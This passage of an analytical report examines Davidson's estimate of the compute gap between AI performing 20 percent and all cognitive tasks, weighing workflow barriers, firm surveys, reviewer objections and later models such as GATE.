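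The evidence on occupations favours Davidson here. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, scored 18,156 tasks from the US government's occupational database for how well they suit machine learning. According to the Hoover Institution, the method applied 23 questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5, to 2,059 work activities shared across the tasks.

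Most occupations included at least some tasks suitable for machine learning, but few were fully automatable. Because these tasks are scattered across occupations, companies would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit from AI, which Davidson expects to be difficult. However, the suitability scores predate large language models, and they don't measure whether automating a task would be profitable.

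### When one weak step spoils the rest

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is economists' standard model of why a single subtask can hold back a whole job. In the model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one failed step ruins the product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who applies the model to automation and argues that making some steps cheaper or more reliable raises the value of the steps people still do.

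Suppose a product takes ten steps and a person gets each one right 99 percent of the time. About 90 products in 100 will have no errors. If an AI that is right 90 percent of the time takes over one step, that number falls to 82. The company saves a tenth of the labour but nearly doubles its failures. It could pay someone to check the AI's work, but that would use up some of the saving.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks and whose output is the product of how well each task is done. Automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Companies may therefore have to adopt AI for several tasks at once, even if AI improves smoothly. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up the tasks AI could do overstate how many workers it will displace. By the same reasoning, such a count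 would put the 20 percent mark too early.

But partial automation can also be worthwhile in their model, because a worker who hands over one task has more time for the rest and can do them better. This can raise workers' income. Whether companies automate a job in pieces or all at once depends on how good the AI is and how much the remaining tasks gain from extra attention.

### Neighbouring steps

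The order of the steps also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a fixed sequence of steps, where AI can do several consecutive steps as a chain. A person checks only the chain's final output, so a long chain takes no more work to check than a short one, though it is more likely to contain a mistake.

Suppose a job has five steps that take a person an hour each. Checking the AI's output takes 55 minutes, the AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and the worker has it start again after a failure.

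- For a single step, the expected checking time is 55 / 0.9 = 61 minutes, so the worker might as well do it by hand.
- For three consecutive steps, it is 55 / 0.9³ = 75 minutes, compared with 180 by hand.

The company gains nothing if the AI can do steps 1, 3 and 5, but the job shrinks from 5 hours to about 3¼ if it can do steps 2, 3 and 4 instead.

Gains can also arrive abruptly. With a 65 percent success rate per step, no chain of these three steps is worth handing to AI, but at 70 percent the best choice is to hand over all three. On the S-shaped benchmark curves discussed earlier, that improvement takes only about 0.1 to 0.3 OOM of compute. Demirer and colleagues add that a company may give AI a step that people do better, because keeping a person in the middle of a chain adds a check. This could narrow the gap by lowering the compute needed for full automation, since AI wouldn't have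 to beat people at every subtask.

They tested these ideas by combining ratings of which tasks AI can do with Anthropic's data on how people use its models. AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance. People were also more likely to use AI for a given step in workflows where they used it for the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, people used it for fewer of those steps when the steps were more scattered. A language model generated the order of the steps for most occupations, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had documented.

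These findings are evidence that workflow barriers exist, but not that the threshold is as high as 80 out of 90. In the five-step example, a chain of two steps is already worth automating at a 90 percent success rate. If the threshold in Davidson's model were two-fifths of a job, partial automation would start 2.9 OOMs before full automation, rather than 0.5.

### Learning by doing the work

Economist Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* gives another reason why automating the first half of a job may be worth little. In the paper, doing one task makes a worker better at related tasks. Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it. If AI writes the code, but the programmer takes twice as long to debug code they didn't write, the job still takes eight hours. Automating the debugging as well would save all eight.

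Trammell therefore expects automating the second half of a job to matter much more than automating the first. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), he says that a recent paper by Shen and Tamkin found basically this effect. The effect should be weaker when the parts of a job have little to do with each other, as with a doctor's diagnoses and billing.

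*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) offers evidence on the other side, arguing that many tasks don't suit full automation and go better when AI assists a worker who guides and refines the result. Such help can be valuable well before AI can do a job alone, but it counts towards the 20 percent mark only if AI takes over some of the lowest-level tasks entirely.

### What companies report

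Recent surveys show that companies use AI widely but have gained little from it so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In their survey, 69 percent of firms actively used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

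Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow", because most firms mainly buy subscriptions. They find gains in labour productivity, but smaller gains appear in firms' accounts. They think this difference reflects a delay in revenue.

We would expect this if partial automation is rarely worthwhile before companies reorganise, but also if AI couldn't yet do much of the work or if few people used it for long. The executives in the larger survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled their speed during that time, they would do only about 4 percent more work in a 40-hour week. We therefore can't tell from the surveys how much of the shortfall is due to unchanged workflows.

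New companies are a better test because they have no old workflows to replace. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) found that startups built around AI were 25 percent smaller than other startups of the same age and industry, with smaller shares of managers and entry-level workers. If existing companies could reorganise as freely, AI might already be able to "readily perform" more work than the surveys imply. But founders choose whether to build around AI, and those who do may differ in other ways.

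Existing companies can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change*, argue that AI makes decisions more varied, which causes problems when decisions in one part of an organisation affect another. Modular organisations, whose parts work independently, should find adoption easier. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI can lead companies to regroup tasks without automating any, just by reducing the context lost between workers. The threshold in Davidson's toy model is therefore likely to fall as AI gets better at handovers.

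### A delay is not a distance

Davidson accounts for workflow barriers by using a smaller effective FLOP gap. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* accepts that a delay in deployment and a smaller gap both shorten takeoff as Davidson measures it, but doubts that the two are always interchangeable and would rather model the delay separately.

One problem is that a delay is measured in years and the gap in OOMs, so no fixed reduction in the gap can represent a delay at every rate of compute growth. Suppose companies need three years to reorganise once AI is technically able to do 20 percent of tasks, and AGI is 4 OOMs further on. If effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, it grows by 1.5 OOMs during the reorganisation, leaving a gap of 2.5. At 1.1 OOMs a year, only 0.7 is left. At 1.7 OOMs a year, developers would train AGI before companies had finished reorganising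 for the first 20 percent.

Under the one-year limit in Davidson's test, slow reorganisation raises the effective FLOP needed for partial automation only if better AI makes reorganisation faster. It probably does for some barriers, since an AI that can work from rough notes doesn't need a formatted plan, and one that rarely makes mistakes needs less checking. But retraining staff, renegotiating contracts and changing licensing rules may take just as long however much compute went into the model. *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation, also leaves out regulations that could protect occupations such as lawyers and judges, though its developers may add them. Such rules could delay full automation as much as 20 percent automation, in which case they wouldn't narrow the gap.

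Automation can come decades after the technology is invented, as it did in telephone exchanges. According to Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, inventors developed automatic switchboards in the 1880s, but American companies still employed about 180,000 operators at the peak in the 1930s and replaced the last manual board only in 1991. AI may spread faster because it can help companies reorganise, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

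The reviewer is mainly worried about the case where AI begins to improve its own software at an accelerating rate. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. If deploying each improvement takes at least 2 months, the doubling time can't fall below 2 months, and 20 doublings take 55 months. Narrowing the effective FLOP gap would make this takeoff look faster, even though the delay slows it. The reviewer thinks delays could plausibly approach zero as AI approaches AGI, but wants Davidson to argue for this explicitly.

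If crossing the gap took decades, companies would have time to reorganise, as with the tail of hard tasks, and partial automation would come early. Davidson sets this possibility aside because his simulations cross even a wide gap in under 20 years. Recent estimates of growth in effective compute imply an even shorter crossing, which strengthens his point about ordinary companies.

This argument is weaker for AI research. The reviewer notes that the work is almost purely cognitive and that AI companies have the skills and incentive to remove any barriers. Davidson also doesn't expect large delays in AI research or chip manufacturing. AI could therefore be doing a large share of AI research while most offices still found it unprofitable to automate a fifth of their work.

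## How the evidence was combined into four orders of magnitude

Davidson weighs eight considerations in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the last of which is workflow barriers. He uses two to limit the size of the gap and the other six to estimate it. When he varied the inputs to his simulations one at a time, only the compute needed for AGI affected takeoff speed more than the gap did.

### Limits on the gap

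The gap is the distance between two amounts of compute, so anything we know about either end limits it. If AGI takes R 2020-FLOP to train, and a system trained with S can't readily perform 20 percent of tasks, then

gap < log10(R / S)

Davidson's median for R is 1e36. He took Cotra's median of 1e35 for transformative AI and added 1 OOM because he thinks AGI is harder to build. The largest training run he knew of, which he believed was Google's PaLM, used 3e24 FLOP. Dividing 1e36 by 3e24 gives 3.3e11, so the gap must be smaller than 11.5 OOMs, which he rounds to 12 in the full report.

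In his published summary, Davidson gives 7.5 OOMs for the same calculation. This must be a slip, because he says in the next line that the limits of current AI tighten the bound, and the tighter bound is 9.

He gets a maximum of 9 OOMs by judging that a training run of about 1e27 FLOP, 300 times as large as PaLM's, still wouldn't produce AI that can readily perform 20 percent of tasks. In the full report he adds that the 20 percent mark is probably above 1e28 FLOP, which would reduce the maximum to 8 OOMs, the top of his range.

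The maximum falls by 1 OOM whenever developers add 1 OOM of effective compute and AI can still do less than a fifth of the work. The table extends his calculation to Grok 4, using the two conversions into 2020-FLOP from the opening section.

| System assumed to fall short of 20 percent | Effective compute | Largest possible gap if AGI takes 1e36 |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 3e24 | 11.5 OOMs |
| A run 300 times larger | 1e27 | 9 |
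| Davidson's "probably" | 1e28 | 8 |
| Grok 4, if software improved 3× a year | 1e29 | 7 |
| Grok 4, if software improved 10× a year | 5e31 | 4.3 |

If the last row is right and Grok 4 fell short of 20 percent automation, the gap can barely exceed Davidson's best guess. But the table keeps the AGI requirement fixed at 1e36. Learning that 5e31 isn't enough to automate 20 percent of cognitive work could also lead someone to raise the AGI requirement above 1e36, and then the gap could be as wide as before.

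These limits also can't rule out a narrow gap, even when a large training run falls short of 20 percent, because AI could stay below that level until shortly before AGI.

### The eight considerations

Davidson's table lists his takeaway from each consideration and the weight he gives it on a scale of 1 to 5. He calls the takeaways very tentative.

| Consideration | Estimate of the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
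| Compute needed to train AGI | Limits it from above | 5 |
| What the best current AI can't do | Limits the lower end | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2, or more if AGI needs a lot of compute |
| How AI ability varies with compute between domains | More than 3, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 |
| How AI ability varies with compute within a domain | More than 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | Best guess 3, 1 plausible | 2 |
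| Human brain size and IQ | Best guess 2 to 3, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Practical barriers to partial automation | Smaller | 4 |

Five rows contain a number we can average. If we count "more than 5" as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5, the weighted average is 58.5 / 14 = 4.2 OOMs. The unweighted average is 4.1, so the weights hardly matter. Dropping any one of these rows gives a weighted average between 3.9 and 4.6.

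The row on practical barriers has one of the highest weights but no number. An estimate of 3.4 OOMs there would bring the average from 4.2 down to exactly 4. The toy model of jobs with 100 tasks suggested much stronger effects. Its result of 0.5 OOM, where AI must do 80 of the 90 subtasks first, would lower the average to 3.4, and its result of 2.3 OOMs, where AI must do only half of them, would lower it to 3.8.

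In the summary, Davidson groups the same evidence differently. He gives about 5 OOMs for the scaling of AI abilities, about 2 for human and animal brains together, and more than 5 for horizon length. The average of 5, 2 and 5 is also 4, but this adds little support because it comes from the same evidence.

The evidence from AI systems points to a gap of about 5 OOMs and the evidence from brains to 2 or 3. Davidson's best guess of 4 lies between them, though neither table has an entry of 4. He thinks a gap below about 2 OOMs would conflict with how AI abilities grow with compute and with AI's likely comparative advantages, while the brain evidence makes him doubt gaps much above 5. If one of the two kinds of evidence is a bad guide to AI, the other would support a gap of about 5 or about 2.5 OOMs instead of 4.

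### How the estimate moves with the AGI requirement

Davidson estimates a gap of 4 OOMs before accounting for how much compute AGI needs, the consideration with the highest weight in his table. If AGI needs only 1e30 2020-FLOP, the limits on the two ends of the gap leave little room between them, and his best guess falls to 2 to 3 OOMs. If it needs 1e38 or more, horizon length and differences between domains matter more, and his best guess rises to 5 or 6.

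In the summary, he also gives a gap for each of three AGI requirements. The table combines both sets of figures and shows where each would put the 20 percent mark.

| AGI requirement | Distance from 1e27 | Davidson's gap | Implied 20 percent mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | 3 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs | 1e27 to 1e28 |
| 1e33 | 6 | 3 | 1e30 |
| 1e36 | 9 | 4 | 1e32 |
| 1e38 | 11 | 5 to 6 | 1e32 to 1e33 |
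| 1e39 | 12 | 6 | 1e33 |

As the AGI requirement rises by 6 OOMs, from 1e33 to 1e39, the 20 percent mark rises by 3. On average, then, Davidson puts half of any extra difficulty of AGI into the gap and half into reaching the 20 percent mark. This seems reasonable if a high requirement comes partly from something all useful AI needs, such as a larger model, and partly from something only the hardest tasks need, such as training on very long examples.

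Davidson ran the model 10,000 times and drew each input at random. Half the draws for an input fell between its low value and his best guess, and half between his best guess and its high value, which alone would give a median gap of 4 orders of magnitude. The median in his simulations was 3.3 because he also made wide gaps more likely in runs where AGI needed a lot of compute.

Some combinations of inputs contradicted the evidence about existing AI. Suppose a run drew an AGI requirement of 1e30 2020-FLOP and a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. On the curve Davidson's model uses, AI could then do 1 percent of tasks at about 1.3e24 2020-FLOP. PaLM had already used more than that, but AI revenue was far less than 1 percent of the world's wages. In such cases, Davidson kept the AGI requirement and redrew the other inputs until the model no longer implied that existing AI could do more than 1 percent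 of the economy's tasks or more than 5 percent of tasks in AI research.

The widest gap that passes the 1 percent test is about 3.8 OOMs if AGI takes 1e30 effective FLOP, 5.8 if it takes 1e33 and 7.8 if it takes 1e36. Narrow gaps always pass, so redrawing the gaps that fail can only lower the median.

Davidson kept the AGI requirement fixed because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the fact that nobody was close to training transformative AI. Changing it again would count that fact twice. His simulations therefore resolved every conflict by changing the gap and other inputs, never by raising that requirement. The 3.3 is his original guess of 4 with the impossible cases removed, not a second estimate. The narrower gap is one reason takeoff lasts about 3 years in the median simulation, rather than the 5 years his best-guess inputs give.

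### Averages and lower bounds

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects to averaging Davidson's estimates because several of them, including those from brains, are lower bounds. If a river is at least 1 metre deep at one point and at least 5 metres deep at another, its greatest depth is at least 5 metres, not 3. The reviewer would therefore take roughly the largest of these bounds.

The reviewer would also drop the evidence on abilities within one domain and give the comparison of benchmarks much more weight, again as a lower bound. The review quotes an estimate of about 4 OOMs for this comparison, but the published table has a lower bound of 3 and a best guess of 5, so Davidson may have changed his table in response.

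The table applies the reviewer's rule to the published figures.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of the five best guesses | 4.2 OOMs |
| Largest lower bound in Davidson's table | More than 5, from horizon length |
| Same, without horizon length | More than 4, from abilities within a domain |
| Same, also without abilities within a domain | More than 3, from differences between domains |
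| Language tasks plus a full penalty for reinforcement learning | More than 8, by the reviewer's sum |

The rule alone doesn't settle whether 4 OOMs is too low. The horizon-length argument implies a gap of more than 5 OOMs, while the reviewer's preferred evidence alone implies more than 3, which is consistent with Davidson's best guess. The choice of animal also matters, because treating the rat comparison as a lower bound brings back a figure of 4 to 6 OOMs.

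The reviewer's last case, a gap of more than 8 OOMs, is close to the limits described above. If AGI requires 1e36 FLOP, that gap would put the 20 percent mark below 1e28, which Davidson thought was probably too low. If the hardest tasks need 4 OOMs for difficulty and 4 more for reinforcement learning, it is more natural to conclude that AGI takes more than 1e36.

Taking the largest figure also biases the result upwards. Suppose five kinds of evidence all estimate the same lower bound of 3 OOMs, each with an independent error of about 1 OOM. Their average will be close to 3, but the largest of the five will be about 4.2 on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error. The rule works for lower bounds we are sure of, but these are uncertain.

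The reviewer also defines the gap slightly differently, measuring from the task that is easiest for AI to the hardest, while Davidson starts at the point where AI can do 20 percent of tasks. In Davidson's simulations, automation begins 2 OOMs below that point, so a 4-OOM gap corresponds to 6 OOMs between the easiest and hardest tasks. Dividing by this ratio of 1.5 converts the reviewer's 8 OOMs to 5.3 and a lower bound of 3 OOMs to 2.

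Workflow barriers also complicate the rule. The other lines of evidence concern only what AI is technically able to do, so even if the technical gap were certainly more than 5 OOMs, the gap as Davidson defines it could be smaller. The lower bounds would hold if he modelled delays separately, as the reviewer prefers.

The objection is strongest against the raw estimates from brains. A lower bound of 1 OOM gives no reason to reduce an estimate of 5 OOMs. Davidson partly deals with this by raising the brain estimates before he combines them, but the result then depends on how much he raises them.

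### Where the width comes from

We can see how much these adjustments change the result by repeating the average without them. For abilities within a domain, the table uses the midpoint between Davidson's 1 OOM from Go and 4 OOMs from the GPT models. For animals, it uses the chimpanzee figure.

| Evidence | Before his main adjustments | Best guess or bound in his table | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
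| Horizon length | 7.5 OOMs | 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Between domains | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Within a domain | 2.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Weighted average | 2.9 | 4.2 | |
| Weighted average without horizon length | 2.1 | 4.0 | |

Excluding horizon length, about half of the 4 OOMs comes from Davidson's allowance for the ways paid work differs from benchmarks, board games and brains. He has good reasons to make an allowance, and the tests of real work discussed earlier support its direction. But he estimates its size by judgement, and he makes much the same judgement in four of the five rows. If he has misjudged how uneven AI is across tasks, all four rows are wrong in the same direction, and averaging them won't cancel the error.

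The rule for converting brain size into training compute matters much less. Switching between Chinchilla scaling and lifetime learning changes the chimpanzee and IQ estimates by about 1 OOM each, but these two rows have 5 of the 14 units of weight, so the average moves by less than 0.4 OOM. Chinchilla scaling has a larger effect on the GPT evidence, where Davidson subtracted about 1 OOM from both comparisons to account for it. If that adjustment counts software progress twice, removing it raises the average from 4.2 to 4.7 OOM.

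How the two ends are defined can change the estimate by more than either of these. Counting 99.9 percent of tasks as "virtually all", instead of 99 percent, adds 1.6 OOMs if task difficulty follows a bell curve. Requiring AI to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent adds 2.4 OOMs to the distance between today's time horizons and month-long tasks. Using a rat instead of a chimpanzee to represent the 20 percent mark adds at least 3 OOMs. More data won't settle these disagreements, because two people can agree on every measurement and still mean different things by 20 and 100 percent.

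The rows also share evidence. Davidson's within-domain and between-domain estimates, which together receive half the weight, both depend on how GPT models improved up to GPT-3, as does his placement of the 20 percent mark. The AlphaStar comparison overlaps with the row on horizon length.

This overlap makes the average less precise than an average of five independent estimates. If each estimate had an independent error of 2 OOMs, the error of their average would be 0.9. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 1.5, and adding more similarly correlated estimates would never bring it below 1.4. Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs is wider than either figure implies, which seems right to me because the rows share so many assumptions.

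### Values that later models used

Most people who have used Davidson's framework since 2023 have kept his gap or adjusted it to fit a different AGI requirement, and few have re-estimated it from evidence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had given Davidson feedback on the report, suggested 2 OOMs when it came out. He thought AGI would take about 3e29 2020-FLOP, and argued that a smaller requirement probably means a smaller gap. This is consistent with Davidson's own figure of 2 to 3 OOMs at 1e30. With a requirement of 3e29 and a gap of 4 OOMs, the model's curve would have had AI doing nearly a tenth of all cognitive tasks in 2022. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore follows from his lower requirement and adds no new evidence about how tasks differ.

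A 2025 update of Davidson's model kept the gap at 4 OOMs from 20 to 100 percent, with 2 more from 1 to 20 percent. It changed the AGI requirement instead. The update's author guessed that the best AI systems of late 2024, at about 1e27 effective FLOP, could do 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. Measuring upwards from there along Davidson's curve gave a requirement of about 2e32, compared with his 1e36. (The update counts in FLOP with 2022 algorithms, a small difference here.)

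Davidson used the AGI requirement to limit the gap, while the update used the gap to calculate the AGI requirement, so any error in the gap carries over directly to the requirement. The guess about current automation matters less. If it is 1 percent instead of 2.5, the same gap gives a requirement of about 5e32. The update's slow scenario also starts from 1 percent, but it widens the distance between 1 and 100 percent automation from 6 OOMs to 8 to allow for a tail of hard tasks, which puts the requirement at about 1e35.

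The fast scenario narrows that distance to 4.5 OOMs, because a lower AGI requirement would otherwise have meant assuming that current AI could already do an implausibly large share of the work. If the part above 20 percent changes in proportion, the slow and fast scenarios correspond to gaps of about 5.3 and 3 OOMs. The central scenario's gap also seems wide by Davidson's standards, because he paired a requirement of 1e33 with a gap of 3 OOMs, while the update pairs a lower requirement with a gap of 4.

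Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* adopts the gap but defines it more loosely, as the distance from the compute at which AI begins to "significantly impact" the world economy to the compute needed for full automation. Between these two points, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If the share starts near zero, a gap of 5 OOMs means each OOM automates another 20 percent of tasks, whereas in Davidson's curve the later OOMs automate more than the early ones.

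Epoch says that users could read the starting point in *GATE* as the point where AI can do 10 or 20 percent of tasks, instead of strictly zero. If a user enters 5 OOMs and the line starts at zero, AI reaches 20 percent after 1 OOM, so the gap in Davidson's sense is 4 OOMs. If the starting point already stands for 20 percent, the same input gives a gap of 5 OOMs. Epoch lets users try a wide range of values because it considers the size of the gap very uncertain.

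*GATE* also counts effective compute relative to the algorithms of 2025, not those of 2020. If better algorithms help more at larger scale, as the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs suggests, a gap copied from Davidson would be too wide.

The original version of the AI Futures Project's model uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder". The project defines this as AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This method replaces Davidson's mixture of brains, games and benchmarks with one measured trend, so anyone can check the estimate as new models appear. But the estimate depends entirely on that trend continuing, and it covers only one occupation. It doesn't show how much more compute is needed for the work that is hardest for AI, which determines the upper end of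 the gap.

Davidson does not seem to have published a new value himself. Coefficient Giving has added a note to his 2023 summary warning that some of its content may be outdated, but the summary's estimate has not changed.
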